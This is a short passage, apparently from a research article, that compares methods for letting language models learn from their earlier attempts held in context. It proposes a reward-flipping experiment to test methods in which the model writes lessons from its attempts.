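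The study also covers only models without special training that have raw attempts in their context. ORBIT gives the model raw attempts too, but trains it to use them. Schema and PRO-LONG keep a full record, but the model mostly queries it or tests a program against it, so a failed attempt can serve as evidence instead of an example to copy. Other methods, which Kwon and colleagues deliberately left out, have the model turn its attempts into written lessons before trying again. A similar experiment could test these methods by flipping the rewards before the model writes its lessons and checking whether its next attempts get worse.
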